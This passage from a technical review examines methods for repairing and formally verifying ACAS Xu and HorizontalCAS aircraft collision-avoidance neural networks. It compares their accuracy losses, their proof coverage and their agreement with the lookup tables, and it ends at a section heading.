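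*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) quotes accuracies of 89.08% to 98.06% for ART, and 88.82% to 95.85% for ART with refinement (splitting). The range with splitting is no better than the range without it. Ranges are a poor guide to averages, but these figures weaken the case that splitting reliably protects accuracy.

Exact computation is slow when the box contains many linear regions. Veritex needed 11,250.7 seconds, just over three hours, to repair φ7 on N(1,9).

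### BIRDNN: faster, but without a proof

Liang and colleagues tried to avoid this drawback with BIRDNN, which again uses single points. It samples inputs from the region where a property fails and sorts them into those that satisfy the property (good) and those that break it (bad). Each bad input gets a new target, the average output of the good inputs whose outputs are closest to its own. If that average would break the property, BIRDNN uses the single closest good output instead. It then retrains the network on the corrected points along with ordinary ones, weighting the two losses equally.

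They compared it with Veritex on three networks, with a limit of three hours.

| Network | Veritex: accuracy | Veritex: seconds | BIRDNN: accuracy | BIRDNN: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(3,3) | 100% | 4.96 | 100% | 1.3 |
| N(1,9) | 100% | 11,250.7 | 100% | 174.7 |
| N(2,9) | 100% | 2,167.16 | 100% | 87.45 |

Veritex timed out on N(1,9) in this comparison, so the time in the table is the one Yang and colleagues reported for their own machine. N(3,3) is an odd choice for a repair because Dong and colleagues found no violation on it. Veritex may have taken only five seconds there because little needed fixing.

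BIRDNN is much faster on the other two networks, but Veritex's time includes a proof, while BIRDNN's 100% comes from 5,000 test points. Those points included both good and bad inputs, and Liang and colleagues define lost performance as the share of good inputs that break the property after the repair. The 100% may therefore mean that every test point satisfies the property, not that the advice stayed the same.

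Liang and colleagues express BIRDNN's guarantee as a probability, q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u, where q is the share of good inputs, v is the share of those that the repair breaks, and u is the share of bad inputs that it fixes. With q = 0.9, v = 0.001 and u = 0.99, the result is 99.81%. This is the probability that a random input from the sampled mixture satisfies the property. They describe it as the probability that the network satisfies the property, but a network that fails on 0.19% of inputs violates it.

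Even if 5,000 independent random inputs all pass, up to about 0.06% of inputs could still fail, at 95% confidence. A fair comparison with Veritex would run a verifier on BIRDNN's networks and add that time to BIRDNN's total. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that BIRDNN's guarantee is only probabilistic and leave a provable version to future work.

BIRDNN also has a second mode that works without retraining. It finds the ten neurons whose outputs differ most between good and bad inputs, then searches for better weights for them. This took about 16 seconds per network and fixed every bad test input in all three. PRDNN, an earlier method that does offer proofs, repaired N(2,9) when it changed the output layer but hung when it changed any other layer. PRDNN generally handles only one- or two-dimensional regions, whereas most of the ACAS Xu boxes have five dimensions.

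### How much accuracy does safety have to cost?

The accuracy that ART lost could be due to the properties themselves or to a side effect of the training. One way to tell is to use a method that changes the advice only where a property requires it. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) built such a method in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and adds a layer that reorders the scores.

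For each input, the layer checks which properties apply. If the scores already satisfy them, it leaves the scores unchanged. Otherwise, it searches for an order of the five advisories that satisfies all of these properties, giving priority to orders that keep the network's top advisory first, and rearranges the same five scores to match.

Leino and colleagues illustrate this with φ2, using the convention that the highest score wins. Suppose the network scores COC at 100, WL at 900, WR at 300, SL at 140 and SR at 500. COC has the lowest score, which breaks φ2. The layer can change the scores to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, in the same order. COC is now third, and the advice is still weak left (WL).

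They prove that the layer changes the first choice only when no permitted order would keep it. φ2 never requires such a change on its own, so enforcing it needn't reduce agreement. φ8 can require one, because a strong turn in its input region can be corrected only by replacing it.

This approach covers nine of the ten properties. It leaves out φ1, which limits the value of a score and not its rank. Leino and colleagues compared it with ART on test sets of 5,000 points per network, labelled by the original networks:

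| Networks | Method | Safe | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | ART | 36 | 94.4% |
| 36 unsafe | Self-correcting | 36 | 100% |
| 9 safe | ART | 9 | 94.3% |
| 9 safe | Self-correcting | 9 | 100% |

They conclude that ART lowers accuracy by nearly six percentage points, even on networks that were already safe. But the table seems to combine two experiments. Its accuracies match those that Lin and colleagues reported without splitting, when three of the 45 networks were not proved safe. With splitting, all 45 were safe and mean accuracies were 96.10% and 96.25%, a drop of a little under four points.

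That is still a substantial drop for the nine safe networks, which had no violations to correct. Two plausible causes are the loose bounds and retraining on only 10,000 points spread over a five-dimensional space. Retraining the same networks on the same points without the property loss would show how much of the drop comes from each.

The self-correcting networks' 100% is also limited evidence, because none of the test points happened to require a change of advice. Such points do exist, and a safe network has to disagree with the original on them, so a network that agreed with the original everywhere would be unsafe.

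A second comparison of the two methods involves predicting whether two vehicles will collide, a problem with 500 properties and its own published data. The original network satisfied 328 properties with 99.9% accuracy. ART raised this to 481 but lowered accuracy to 96.8%, and ART without splitting satisfied 420 with 86.3% accuracy. The self-correcting network satisfied all 500 and kept the original 99.9% accuracy. ART's bounds can therefore fail to reach zero even on a fairly small network, while the self-correcting network's extra layer works whenever the conditions don't contradict each other.

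These safety counts follow from a mathematical proof about the layer, so they need neither a verifier nor bounds on the network. But the layer has to run with every prediction. On ACAS Xu it added 0.26 milliseconds per input, which made predictions up to eight times slower. Leino and colleagues measured this on a powerful graphics card, and the timing on an aircraft's computer could be quite different. They also tried training the networks with the layer attached, but saw no clear advantage over adding it after training.

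The layer acts only inside a property's box, which severely limits its effect for φ3. At φ3's closing speeds, the intruder crosses the box's 300-foot range of distances in less than 0.16 seconds, and just outside the box the layer leaves a bad COC advisory in place. A proof for a retrained network also covers only the box, but the network's scores vary continuously, so a correction with some margin will hold for nearby encounters too.

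## What happened when Marabou was put inside the retraining loop?

SpecRepair typically runs its verifier only once, at the end of a repair. In *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, a master's thesis at the University of Padova (2024–2025), Muraro instead ran Marabou after every round of retraining. He retrained 40 collision-avoidance networks on eight properties, and every run ended with a proof. The networks' agreement with the lookup table usually fell by about one percentage point, but by nine in the worst case. Some of the proofs cover much less than the descriptions of the properties suggest.

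### HorizontalCAS, a system with a public table

Muraro used HorizontalCAS, an open-source system related to ACAS Xu that Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) introduced in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Both aircraft fly at constant speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder, so the networks have only three inputs: the distance ρ, the bearing θ and the relative heading ψ. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of τ (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 seconds), which gives 40 networks. The chosen advisory is the one with the highest score, rather than the lowest as in the published ACAS Xu networks.

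The table has 21.8 million states but takes only a few minutes to regenerate, so Muraro could compare his retrained networks with the table itself as well as with the networks he started from.

Muraro's networks have 248 ReLU units each, in five hidden layers of 128, 64, 32, 16 and 8. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), they agreed with the HorizontalCAS table on 98.9% of inputs on average. Julian and Kochenderfer had reached 97.9% with smaller networks. Muraro's networks take up 2 MB in total and the table takes up 40.6 MB, so they compress it by a factor of about 20. Muraro gives a factor of 1,000 because he compares them with the 2 GB ACAS Xu table instead.

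Each network's training set has 53,792 entries, which is the number of combinations of distance, bearing and heading (32 × 41 × 41) in the table for one previous advisory and one τ. The training set therefore seems to include every relevant table entry, leaving none for a separate test. This is reasonable for compressing a table, but the accuracy figures don't cover points between entries.

### How the loop works

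For each network and property, Muraro repeated four steps:

1. Marabou searches the property's region for a counterexample. If there is none, the network is finished.
2. A small optimisation program keeps the counterexample's input and finds the nearest set of scores that satisfies the property.
3. The loop adds ten new points to the training set, all with this input and with slightly varied versions of the corrected scores.
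4. The network trains for one epoch on the enlarged set, and the loop returns to step 1.

One pass through the loop counts as an attempt and took a few seconds.

The property affects training only through these new points. The loss is the usual asymmetric squared error, with a penalty factor of about four. Unlike DL2's logic loss, it has no term for the property.

The correction in step 2 is a quadratic programme, which minimises a sum of squares under linear conditions. Suppose that strong right (SR) must have the highest score, and that at the counterexample the network scores COC at 0.2, WL at 0.1, WR at 0.5, SL at 0.0 and SR at 0.3. The programme finds the changes s₁ to s₅ with the smallest sum of squares that leave SR at least as high as every other score. Either raising SR to 0.5 or lowering WR to 0.3 gives a sum of squares of 0.2² = 0.04. Moving each by 0.1 gives 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02,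 the smallest possible, so the corrected scores are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.0 and 0.4.

This is a tie, so a network that learned it exactly would have no margin. The variation in step 3 adds a little margin. Muraro changed the scores by random amounts of up to 0.05 and checked that each result still satisfied the property. If the amounts for WR and SR are independent and both positive, SR is ahead by about 0.017 on average among the points that pass. The asymmetric loss also helps, because SR is now the best advisory at this input and the loss adds an extra penalty for scoring it too low.

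Ten points are a tiny share of 53,792, so a single correction has little weight in the next epoch. Its weight grows only when Marabou keeps returning counterexamples from the same area. SpecRepair gets a similar effect by doubling the penalty on any counterexample that remains.

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin introduced the method in 2024 in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, where they applied it to a household robot's choice of actions (Zavatteri and Bresolin also supervised Muraro's thesis). They restarted from random weights in every round and used the general-purpose solver Gurobi for verification. Their runs took between 2 and 136 rounds, and the longest lasted more than 14 hours. Most of that time went into training. Muraro avoided most of this training time by keeping the trained weights and running a single epoch per round.

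They also argue that the loop ends with high probability, because a finite number of samples is enough to learn a function of this kind. But that result limits how often a network errs on random samples. Marabou accepts a network only if it has no violations, and its counterexamples aren't a random sample, so this doesn't prove that the loop must end. In practice, all 169 of Muraro's repairs ended, the longest after 109 attempts.

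### The eight properties

Muraro adapted his properties from published ones for ACAS Xu and numbered them φ1 to φ8. They are labeled H1 to H8 here to avoid confusion with the ten properties from 2017. The regions below are as he gives them, with angles in radians.

| Property | Plain meaning | Distance (feet) | Bearing θ | Heading ψ | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Intruder very near, on the left: strong right | 250 to 400 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.141592, plus up to 0.005 | All 40 |
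| H2 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not COC | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0.06 to 0.06 | 3.10 to 3.14 | All 40 |
| H3 | Intruder far away on the left: COC | 36,000 to 60,760 | 0.7 to 3.141592 | 3.141592, plus up to 0.01 | All 40 |
| H4 | Intruder nearby on the right after a weak right: strong left | 2,000 to 5,000 | −3.141592 to −0.7 | As H3 | 8 |
| H5 | Intruder far away, even in front: COC | 44,000 to 50,000 | −1 to 1 | As H3 | All 40 |
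| H6 | Intruder very near, on the right: strong left | 250 to 400 | −0.4 to −0.2 | As H1 | All 40 |
| H7 | Intruder far away on the right: COC | 36,000 to 60,760 | −3.141592 to −0.7 | As H3 | All 40 |
| H8 | Intruder nearby on the left after a weak left: strong right | 2,000 to 5,000 | 0.7 to 3.141592 | As H3 | 8 |

H1 resembles φ5, H2 resembles φ3, H3 resembles φ10 and H4 resembles φ9. Katz and colleagues wrote φ5, φ9 and φ10 for one network each, whereas Muraro applies H1 and H3 to every network and H4 to all eight networks whose previous advisory was weak right.

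### Results

The table gives average accuracy before and after retraining. The attempts and accuracies cover all 40 networks for H1, but only the networks that needed repair for H3, H6 and H7.

| Property | Already satisfied | Repaired | Mean attempts | Mean accuracy, before and after | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 of 40 | 39 | 11.1 | 98.9% → 98.0% | 1.7 |
| H2 | 40 of 40 | 0 | – | – | – |
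| H3 | 26 of 40 | 14 | 3.29 | 98.8% → 97.7% | 6.3 |
| H4 | 0 of 8 | 8 | 44.38 | 98.3% → 96.3% | 6.2 |
| H5 | 0 of 40 | 40 | 6.7 | 98.9% → 97.7% | 9.1 |
| H6 | 35 of 40 | 5 | 13.0 | 98.5% → 98.0% | 0.8 |
| H7 | 25 of 40 | 15 | 2.27 | 98.8% → 98.1% | 1.6 |
| H8 | 0 of 8 | 8 | 45.13 | 98.4% → 97.1% | 2.6 |
| H1, H2, H3, H5, H6 and H7 together | 0 of 40 | 40 | 13.93 | 98.9% → 97.6% | 8.1 |

Only networks for a previous right-turn advisory violated H3, where the intruder is on the left, and only those for a previous left-turn advisory violated H7, where the intruder is on the right. In both cases, the network kept turning away from a distant intruder when the property required COC. This fits the original ACAS Xu networks' bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which explains many of their φ2 violations. Repairing the H3 and H7 violations took only two or three attempts on average.

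H5 seems to conflict with the table, since all 40 networks violated it. Julian and Kochenderfer write that HorizontalCAS starts alerting as soon as an intruder enters its sensing region, so the table probably advises a turn in much of the area where H5 requires COC. Retraining for H5 would then deliberately make the networks depart from the table. The change is probably harmless, because in one of their safety analyses the system could ignore an intruder straight ahead until it was about 11,600 feet away and still avoid it.

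H4 and H8 were the hardest, and Muraro acknowledges that both conflict with the training data. The loop adds corrected points but leaves the table's entries in place, so the network has to fit contradictory targets in these regions. Removing the conflicting entries before retraining would probably have saved many attempts.

The geometry suggests that the table's advice is more reasonable here than H4's requirement. In H4's region, the intruder flies in almost exactly the opposite direction to the ownship and is at least 40 degrees to the right of its nose. Across nearly two-thirds of the region's bearings, the intruder has already passed and is moving away. If neither aircraft turned, they would never come closer than about 1,290 feet, well outside the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. H4 still requires a hard left turn straight after a weak right, and the table's reward function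 penalises such reversals. φ9, which H4 resembles, covers bearings much closer to straight ahead, where the aircraft could collide.

H1 is odd for a different reason. A network's choice between weak right and strong right has little effect on safety in the region it covers. An intruder 250 to 400 feet away is already inside the 500-foot limit, and at a closing speed of 385 feet per second it passes the ownship in about a second. For the 35 networks with τ of five seconds or more, it has passed before the aircraft lose vertical separation. All five scores may be nearly equal in this region, which could also help explain why only one network satisfied H1 when 35 satisfied H6, its counterpart on the other side.

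### Did six properties take more work than one?

In the joint run, Marabou checks each of the six properties separately, and the loop adds ten points for every counterexample before the next epoch. The joint run took 13.93 attempts on average, compared with 11.1 for H1 alone. Muraro concludes that it needs about as many training steps as the hardest single property.

His tables support this even more strongly than his own comparison does. H1 isn't the hardest property for every network. The hardest of the six properties for each network takes an average of 12.95 attempts, which is very close to 13.93.

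Individual runs vary a lot, though. The network for a previous weak left and τ = 40 needed 57 attempts for H1 alone but only six for all six properties together. The neighbouring network with τ = 30 needed at most five attempts for any single property but 38 for the joint run. On ten of the 40 networks, the joint run was shorter than the run for at least one of the individual properties. Muraro reports one run per case, so small differences between averages may be due to chance.

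Muraro's method assumes that no two properties cover the same inputs, because contradictory requirements could make the loop impossible to finish. The six properties don't quite meet this condition, because H5 overlaps with H3 and H7 at bearings between 0.7 and 1 radian left or right and distances of 44,000 to 50,000 feet. All three require COC, so the overlap creates no contradiction.

### What the repairs cost in accuracy

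Muraro reports that accuracy fell by an average of "0.0087 percentage points" for H1, but his tables list accuracy as a fraction. On the first network, for example, it fell from 0.9845 to 0.9747, which is 0.98 percentage points. The average loss for H1 is about 0.9 points, a hundred times the reported figure, and the same correction applies to the other properties.

Drops in accuracy of this size matter because the networks made so few errors to begin with. In the joint run, the average share of inputs given the wrong advice more than doubled, from 1.1% to 2.4%.

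The worst single result came when Muraro retrained the network for a previous advisory of weak right and τ = 10 to satisfy H5. Its accuracy fell from 0.9362 to 0.8455. In the joint run, the worst result was on the network for a previous advisory of weak left and τ = 30. Its accuracy fell from 0.9948 to 0.9140, so it gave wrong advice on about one input in 12, up from one in 190.

These large losses probably come from the training procedure rather than from the properties. The network that lost nine points on H5 alone lost only 1.3 in the joint run, which also included H5, so it can satisfy H5 with a much smaller loss.

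The shortest repairs suggest the same. Thirteen needed only one attempt, which added ten training points and ran for one epoch, yet they lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average. Ten points among more than 50,000 seem too few to explain that loss. A network's accuracy can vary from one epoch to the next, and the loop stops at the first network that Marabou accepts, regardless of its accuracy. Retraining each network for one epoch without new points would show how much of the loss comes from this variation. The loop could also run for a few more epochs, with little extra computation, and keep the most accurate network that passes.

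### What the proofs cover

Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks", because a correct advisory in one region doesn't guarantee that an encounter ends safely. To verify whole encounters for their own HorizontalCAS networks, they divided the input space into 74.1 million cells, used ReluVal to find every advisory that a network could give in each cell, and followed the possible movements of both aircraft second by second. The analysis took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. It proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart if the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns exactly as advised.

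That proof doesn't apply to Muraro's networks, which differ in size and inputs and give different advice after retraining. Even for the original networks, allowing the turn rates to vary slightly more removed the guarantee.

Muraro's proofs cover very thin regions. For every property except H2, the heading interval is 0.005 or 0.01 radians wide (at most 0.6 degrees). If the table's 41 headings are evenly spaced, they are nine degrees apart, so each interval lies next to a single table heading. Thin regions are also easier for Marabou to check, which helps explain why an attempt took only a few seconds.

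The position of these intervals is a bigger problem. They start at 3.141592, just below π, and run upwards, but the heading input ends at π because a heading slightly beyond 180 degrees becomes one slightly above −180 degrees. Taken literally, nearly the whole interval lies outside the network's input range, and the proof covers little more than a heading of exactly 180 degrees. The 2017 properties start their intervals at −π, which keeps them inside the range. π and −π are the same direction but different inputs to the network, so it could satisfy H1 at one end and break it at the other. Running Marabou on the finished networks with the intervals moved to −π would show whether H1 holds there too.

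H3 and H7 also extend beyond the training data, to 60,760 feet, while Muraro's distances end at 56,000 feet. This is less serious, because the proof also covers some encounters that the system would never be used in.

Two more oddities in the printed formulas change what Marabou would have proved:

- H2 limits the bearing to 0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, a single direction about 3.4 degrees to the left. φ3 has −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, so Muraro has probably lost a minus sign. If the program had the same error, the result that all 40 networks satisfy H2 covers one bearing and not the patch straight ahead.
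- H8's description requires a strong right turn, but its formula requires strong left to have the highest score. The intruder is on the left, so the formula would teach the network to turn towards it.

For H8, the description is more likely to match what Muraro ran, because he calls H8 the mirror image of H4 and the two needed almost the same number of attempts. Checking the specifications in his public code would settle both points and the question of the heading intervals.

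### Letting a solver change the weights

Muraro's loop uses gradient descent to find weights that fit the corrected points. A solver can instead compute new weights directly, as Marabou does in minimal modification, a method Goldberger, Katz and colleagues proposed in 2020. In a follow-up to their 2024 paper, Zavatteri and colleagues describe what is probably the same method. As they describe it, the method keeps a list of inputs on which the network fails, finds a change to the weights that corrects all of them at once, verifies the result, and repeats if the verifier finds another failure.

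The small network from earlier sections shows how the two approaches differ. It computes y = a·p + b·q, where p = max(0, x), q = max(0, −x), a = 1 and b = 0.5. The property is y ≤ 0.95 for x between −1 and 1. If the verifier returns x = 0.96, then p is 0.96 and q is 0, so the new weight must satisfy 0.96a ≤ 0.95. The smallest change lowers a to about 0.99. The verifier then finds another failure, say x = 1, which requires a ≤ 0.95, and the next correction makes the property hold for every x in that range. Muraro's loop would instead add points near (0.96, 0.95) to the training data, and the next epoch would determine how far a moves.

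The calculation is easy here because a and b are in the last layer. At a known input, changes to the last layer do not affect p and q, so each requirement is linear in the weights. If earlier weights also change, ReLUs can switch on or off and the requirements are no longer linear. Kheterpal and Jeannin describe the general problem as NP-complete in the worst case, but the last-layer version as a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. Zavatteri and colleagues give this as the reason the method they describe changes only the last layer. Their own loop can adjust every weight, but an epoch of training is not guaranteed to correct the listed failures.

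Minimal modification has not worked well on ACAS Xu so far. In the SpecRepair comparison, it repaired none of the 36 cases within three hours. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues say its reliance on constraint solving limits how well it scales. Muraro also used Marabou, with much better results, but he used it only to check properties, on networks with three inputs instead of five. The two experiments therefore don't show which method would do better on the same network.

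PRDNN, by Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), also uses linear programming, but it can repair a whole region without collecting counterexamples one by one. Because the network is linear on each piece of the region, a linear condition that holds at the corners of a piece holds throughout it. In the small network, the pieces are the two halves of the interval, with corners at −1, 0 and 1. The property requires b ≤ 0.95 at −1 and a ≤ 0.95 at 1, and adds no constraint at 0. The smallest change that meets both constraints is to set a = 0.95, which proves the property in a single step.

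The difficulty is that the number of pieces and corners rises steeply with the number of input dimensions. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that PRDNN supports only two-dimensional regions for networks the size of ACAS Xu's. APRNN, a 2023 successor that preserves the network's architecture, also has an input limit. Kheterpal and Jeannin note that researchers have used both tools to correct counterexamples in some of the ACAS Xu networks.

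HorizontalCAS would suit these tools much better. With the heading held at exactly 180 degrees, the regions of H1 and H3 to H8 become rectangles in distance and bearing, and H2 as printed already has only two dimensions. One could try repairing the same 40 networks on those slices with PRDNN and use the table to measure any loss of accuracy. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind.

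## Do the retrained networks still give the lookup table's advice?

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether retrained ACAS Xu networks still give the lookup table's advice. Without access to the table, most researchers compare a retrained network with the original network. Muraro instead used the public HorizontalCAS table. Neither comparison shows whether the aircraft stay apart, because that depends on a series of advisories.

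### What each agreement figure compares

| Study | Reference | Test inputs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and colleagues (original training) | ACAS Xu table | All 120 million table states | Same advisory; score error |
| Bauer-Marquart and colleagues | Original network | Uniform sample | Same advisory; score error |
| Boetius and colleagues | Original network | Grid of over 24 million inputs per network, minus those where the original breaks φ2 | Same advisory; score error |
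| Lin and colleagues (ART) | Original network | 5,000 uniform random points | Same advisory |
| Leino and colleagues | Original network | 5,000 points per network | Same advisory |
| Liang and colleagues (BIRDNN) | Probably the property itself | 5,000 points | Share that satisfy the property |
| Muraro | HorizontalCAS table | All 53,792 entries per network | Same advisory |

Yang and colleagues repaired 11 unsafe networks in an experiment they label HorizontalCAS, but the 45 networks they describe, each with five continuous inputs and 300 ReLUs, are the ACAS Xu networks. They compare accuracy with the original model rather than with the public HorizontalCAS table. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) adjusts a network's last layer to correct two small sets of misclassified points, and takes the correct answer, weak left, from the ACAS Xu table. This doesn't measure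 how often the repaired network agrees with the table at other points.

If the original network is compared with both the table and the retrained network on the same inputs, the two agreement rates limit how often the retrained network can give the table's advice. Suppose the original gives the table's advice on 98% of inputs, and the retrained network gives the original's advice on 99.5%. The retrained network then matches the table on between 97.5% and 98.5% of inputs, so retraining could have raised or lowered agreement with the table. If the retrained network matched the original on only 96% of inputs, roughly ART's average, the range would be 94% to 98%, so it could at best match the table as often as the original did.

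How often a network appears to match the table also depends on the test inputs. When Julian and colleagues shrank the ACAS Xu table, they removed states from areas where the scores vary smoothly. The remaining states are denser where the scores change quickly, and a network probably makes more mistakes there. The same network would probably make fewer mistakes on a uniform sample, which gives those areas less weight.

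### Same advice, different scores

A network can keep giving the same advisory even when its scores change greatly. nRepair's networks gave the original advice on most test inputs, although their scores had moved by about 2,000 on average, compared with a standard deviation of about 18 for the scores in the 2018 table. Dong and colleagues let nRepair modify at most 15 of a network's 300 neurons, so changing a few neurons can shift the scores this much.

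An equal shift in all five scores is harmless, but other changes matter when the system combines scores. According to Julian and colleagues, the system takes a weighted sum of the scores for several possible states when the sensors are uncertain, and it can add together the scores for each intruder when there are several.

In this invented example with two intruders, the lowest total wins:

| | COC | WL | WR | SL | SR | Advice |
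|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder A, original network | 40 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 35 | WL |
| Intruder A, repaired network | 4,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 | WL |
| Intruder B | 20 | 60 | 5 | 70 | 8 | WR |
| A (original) + B | 60 | 70 | 35 | 85 | 43 | WR |
| A (repaired) + B | 4,020 | 70 | 3,005 | 1,570 | 3,508 | WL |

For intruder A alone, the repaired network gives the same advice as the original, although its scores differ by 2,376 on average. When both intruders are present, the advice changes from weak right to weak left because A's inflated scores outweigh B's.

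Julian and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with their networks. The designers tune the system with penalties that are added to the scores during flight, for instance to stop it from ending a strong turn too early. The asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the best and second-best scores, so these penalties changed the networks' advice less often than the table's. In simulation, the probability of reversing a turn was 4.35% for the networks and 2.70% for the table. Taking the penalties into account during training reduced the networks' probability to 3.14%.

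Reporting only the share of unchanged advisories would miss this kind of damage. The average score error has the opposite weakness, because it counts even a harmless change in which all five scores rise by the same amount. Comparing the gaps between scores would avoid both problems.

### How much can 99.5% agreement hide?

Consider every encounter in which the intruder is within 5,000 feet, no more than 20 degrees from straight ahead, and flying within 20 degrees of the opposite direction. If each aircraft flies at 500 feet per second, they are at most about five seconds from meeting. The distance condition covers 8.2% of the range from 0 to 60,760 feet, and each angle condition covers 40 of 360 degrees, or 11.1%. The share of the input space is therefore

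0.082 × 0.111 × 0.111 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

A retrained network could give different advice in every one of these encounters and still agree with the original on 99.9% of uniformly sampled inputs. SpecRepair's median agreement was 99.5%, so a network at that median could disagree with the original throughout five regions of this size.

The regions of the safety properties are much smaller still. φ3, which rules out COC when an approaching intruder is straight ahead, covers about 25 billionths of the input space. A grid of 24 million evenly spread inputs would have less than one point in that region on average. Retraining a network for φ2 could therefore break φ3 without visibly changing the network's agreement with the lookup table. A single verifier query would detect the violation, so all the properties that held before a repair are worth rechecking, along with the one being repaired.

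Reporting agreement separately for each advisory would also help, because COC is correct over large parts of the input space and easy to learn.

### Does the table itself satisfy the properties?

If the table breaks a property, a network can't both satisfy the property and copy the table perfectly. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked whether five ACAS Xu tables, one for each previous advisory, satisfy the properties. These appear to be the tables of ED-275, the 2020 European standard for ACAS Xu. Each has nearly 90 million states and ten values of τ. The published networks learned from an earlier table, with 120 million states in total and nine values of τ, so the results may not apply exactly to that table.

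A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Boniol and colleagues write each table state as 30 bits, and the diagram tests one bit at a time until it reaches an answer. The diagram stores identical branches only once, which saves a lot of space because neighbouring states usually have the same advice.

To check a property, they build a second diagram for the states in the property's region and intersect it with the states where the table gives forbidden advice. If nothing is left, the property holds at every table state in the region. Any state that is left is a counterexample. These were the results:

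| Property | Holds after | Fails after | Previous advisories in the 2017 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | WL, WR | COC, SL, SR | All five |
| φ2 | WL, WR | COC, SL, SR | WL, WR, SL, SR |
| φ3, φ4 | All five | – | All five |
| φ5 | COC, WL, SL | WR, SR | COC |
| φ6 | All five | – | COC |
| φ7 | COC, SL, SR | WL, WR | COC |
| φ8 | WL | – | WL |
| φ9 | All five | – | WR |
| φ10 | All five | – | SL |

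Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties proved on the networks do not hold in the lookup table. Some of these failures arise because they apply the properties more widely than Katz and colleagues did in 2017. φ5 and φ7 fail only after previous advisories that the 2017 definitions exclude. Muraro's H1 also extends a property like φ5 to every previous advisory, so it may require turns that a well-designed table wouldn't advise.

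The failures of φ1 and φ2 fall within the original definitions, but the check can't have used the original conditions. φ1 limits the COC score and φ2 concerns the advisory with the worst score, while the diagrams store only the winning advisory. Boniol and colleagues don't explain how they translated them, but the results for the two properties are identical, as you'd expect if both became the same condition on the advice. It is therefore unknown whether the table satisfies φ2, the property that nearly all the published repairs target.

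Some of the "holds" results may be based on very few table states. If the 39 bearings in each table are evenly spaced, they are about 9.5 degrees apart, and φ3's narrow region straight ahead contains only one. A region with no table states would pass automatically. In flight, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest table state, which may lie outside the property's region, so a stricter check would also include those neighbouring states.

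The table satisfies φ7 when the previous advisory is COC, where N(1,9) violates it, and φ8 when the previous advisory is weak left, where N(2,9) violates it. If the older table did too, these violations are copying errors, and correcting them would bring the networks closer to the table. Katz and colleagues' counterexample to φ8 is consistent with this, because the network disagreed with the table there. Such a correction would lower measured agreement in a study that uses the original network as its reference.

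### How closely do the original networks match this newer table?

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the published networks, N(1,1) to N(5,1), with their tables:

| Network | Agreement where the table advises COC | Agreement where it advises a turn |
|---|---|---|
| N(1,1) | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| N(2,1) | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| N(3,1) | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| N(4,1) | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| N(5,1) | 98.22% | 59.87% |

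Boniol and colleagues see this as a systematic weakness of neural networks in the regions that matter most for safety. But a difference between the two tables could explain much of the gap, since Julian and colleagues' large network reproduced 90–94% of the turns in the table it had learned from. Boniol and colleagues also don't say whether they limited the test to τ = 0, the only value these five networks handle. If they included other values, the figures would be too low.

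Even so, the comparison shows that an overall average can be misleading. If the table advised COC in 90% of states, N(1,1) would agree with it in 0.9 × 97.76% + 0.1 × 57.44% ≈ 93.7% of all states, despite disagreeing in more than four in ten of the states where the table advises a turn.

The decision diagrams give the table's advice at every state, so they introduce no copying errors. Together, the five diagrams take up about 12 MB, well under the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues considered safe for existing hardware. For encounters with one intruder, the diagrams are a serious alternative to retraining a network. But they don't store scores, so they can't combine the advice for several intruders. They also reproduce any mistakes in the table.

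### A property that compares two speeds

Each of the ten original properties sets fixed limits on each input. Boniol and colleagues add an eleventh that compares two inputs. If the intruder is directly behind, flying almost the same way and no faster than the ownship, the system should advise COC:

- v_int ≤ v_own;
- 8,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000;
- −3.1416 ≤ θ ≤ −3.1316;
- −0.06 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.06.

Property 11 held in all five tables, which makes sense because an intruder in this position can hardly catch up if both aircraft fly straight.

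They present such relational properties as an advantage of decision diagrams over network verifiers, which typically work with boxes. Some verifiers do have this limitation, but Marabou can handle v_int ≤ v_own because it is a linear inequality. Marabou could therefore check Property 11 on the original and retrained networks too. The check would be more complete if it included bearings just below π, which also mean "directly behind" but are missing from the formula.

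### When is disagreement with the table required?

Where a safety property conflicts with the lookup table, a network that satisfies the property must disagree with the table, so this disagreement is not a defect of the training. The smaller the region of conflict, the less of the total disagreement it can explain.

The HorizontalCAS property H5 requires COC for some distant intruders in front, which probably conflicts with the table. If the table's angles are evenly spaced, H5 covers one of its 41 headings and 13 of its 41 bearings. That would be 0.8% of the entries (13 of 1,681 angle combinations) if H5 applied at every distance, but it applies only between 44,000 and 50,000 feet, so the true share is probably closer to 0.1%. Retraining for H5 lowered agreement with the table by an average of 1.2 percentage points, so most of the loss was on entries that H5 doesn't cover.

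A retraining study with access to a lookup table could count the inputs where the table's advice breaks the property, then separately report how often the network agrees with the table on the remaining inputs. Boetius and colleagues did something similar for φ2 with their filtered test grid.

### Do agreement and proofs prevent collisions?

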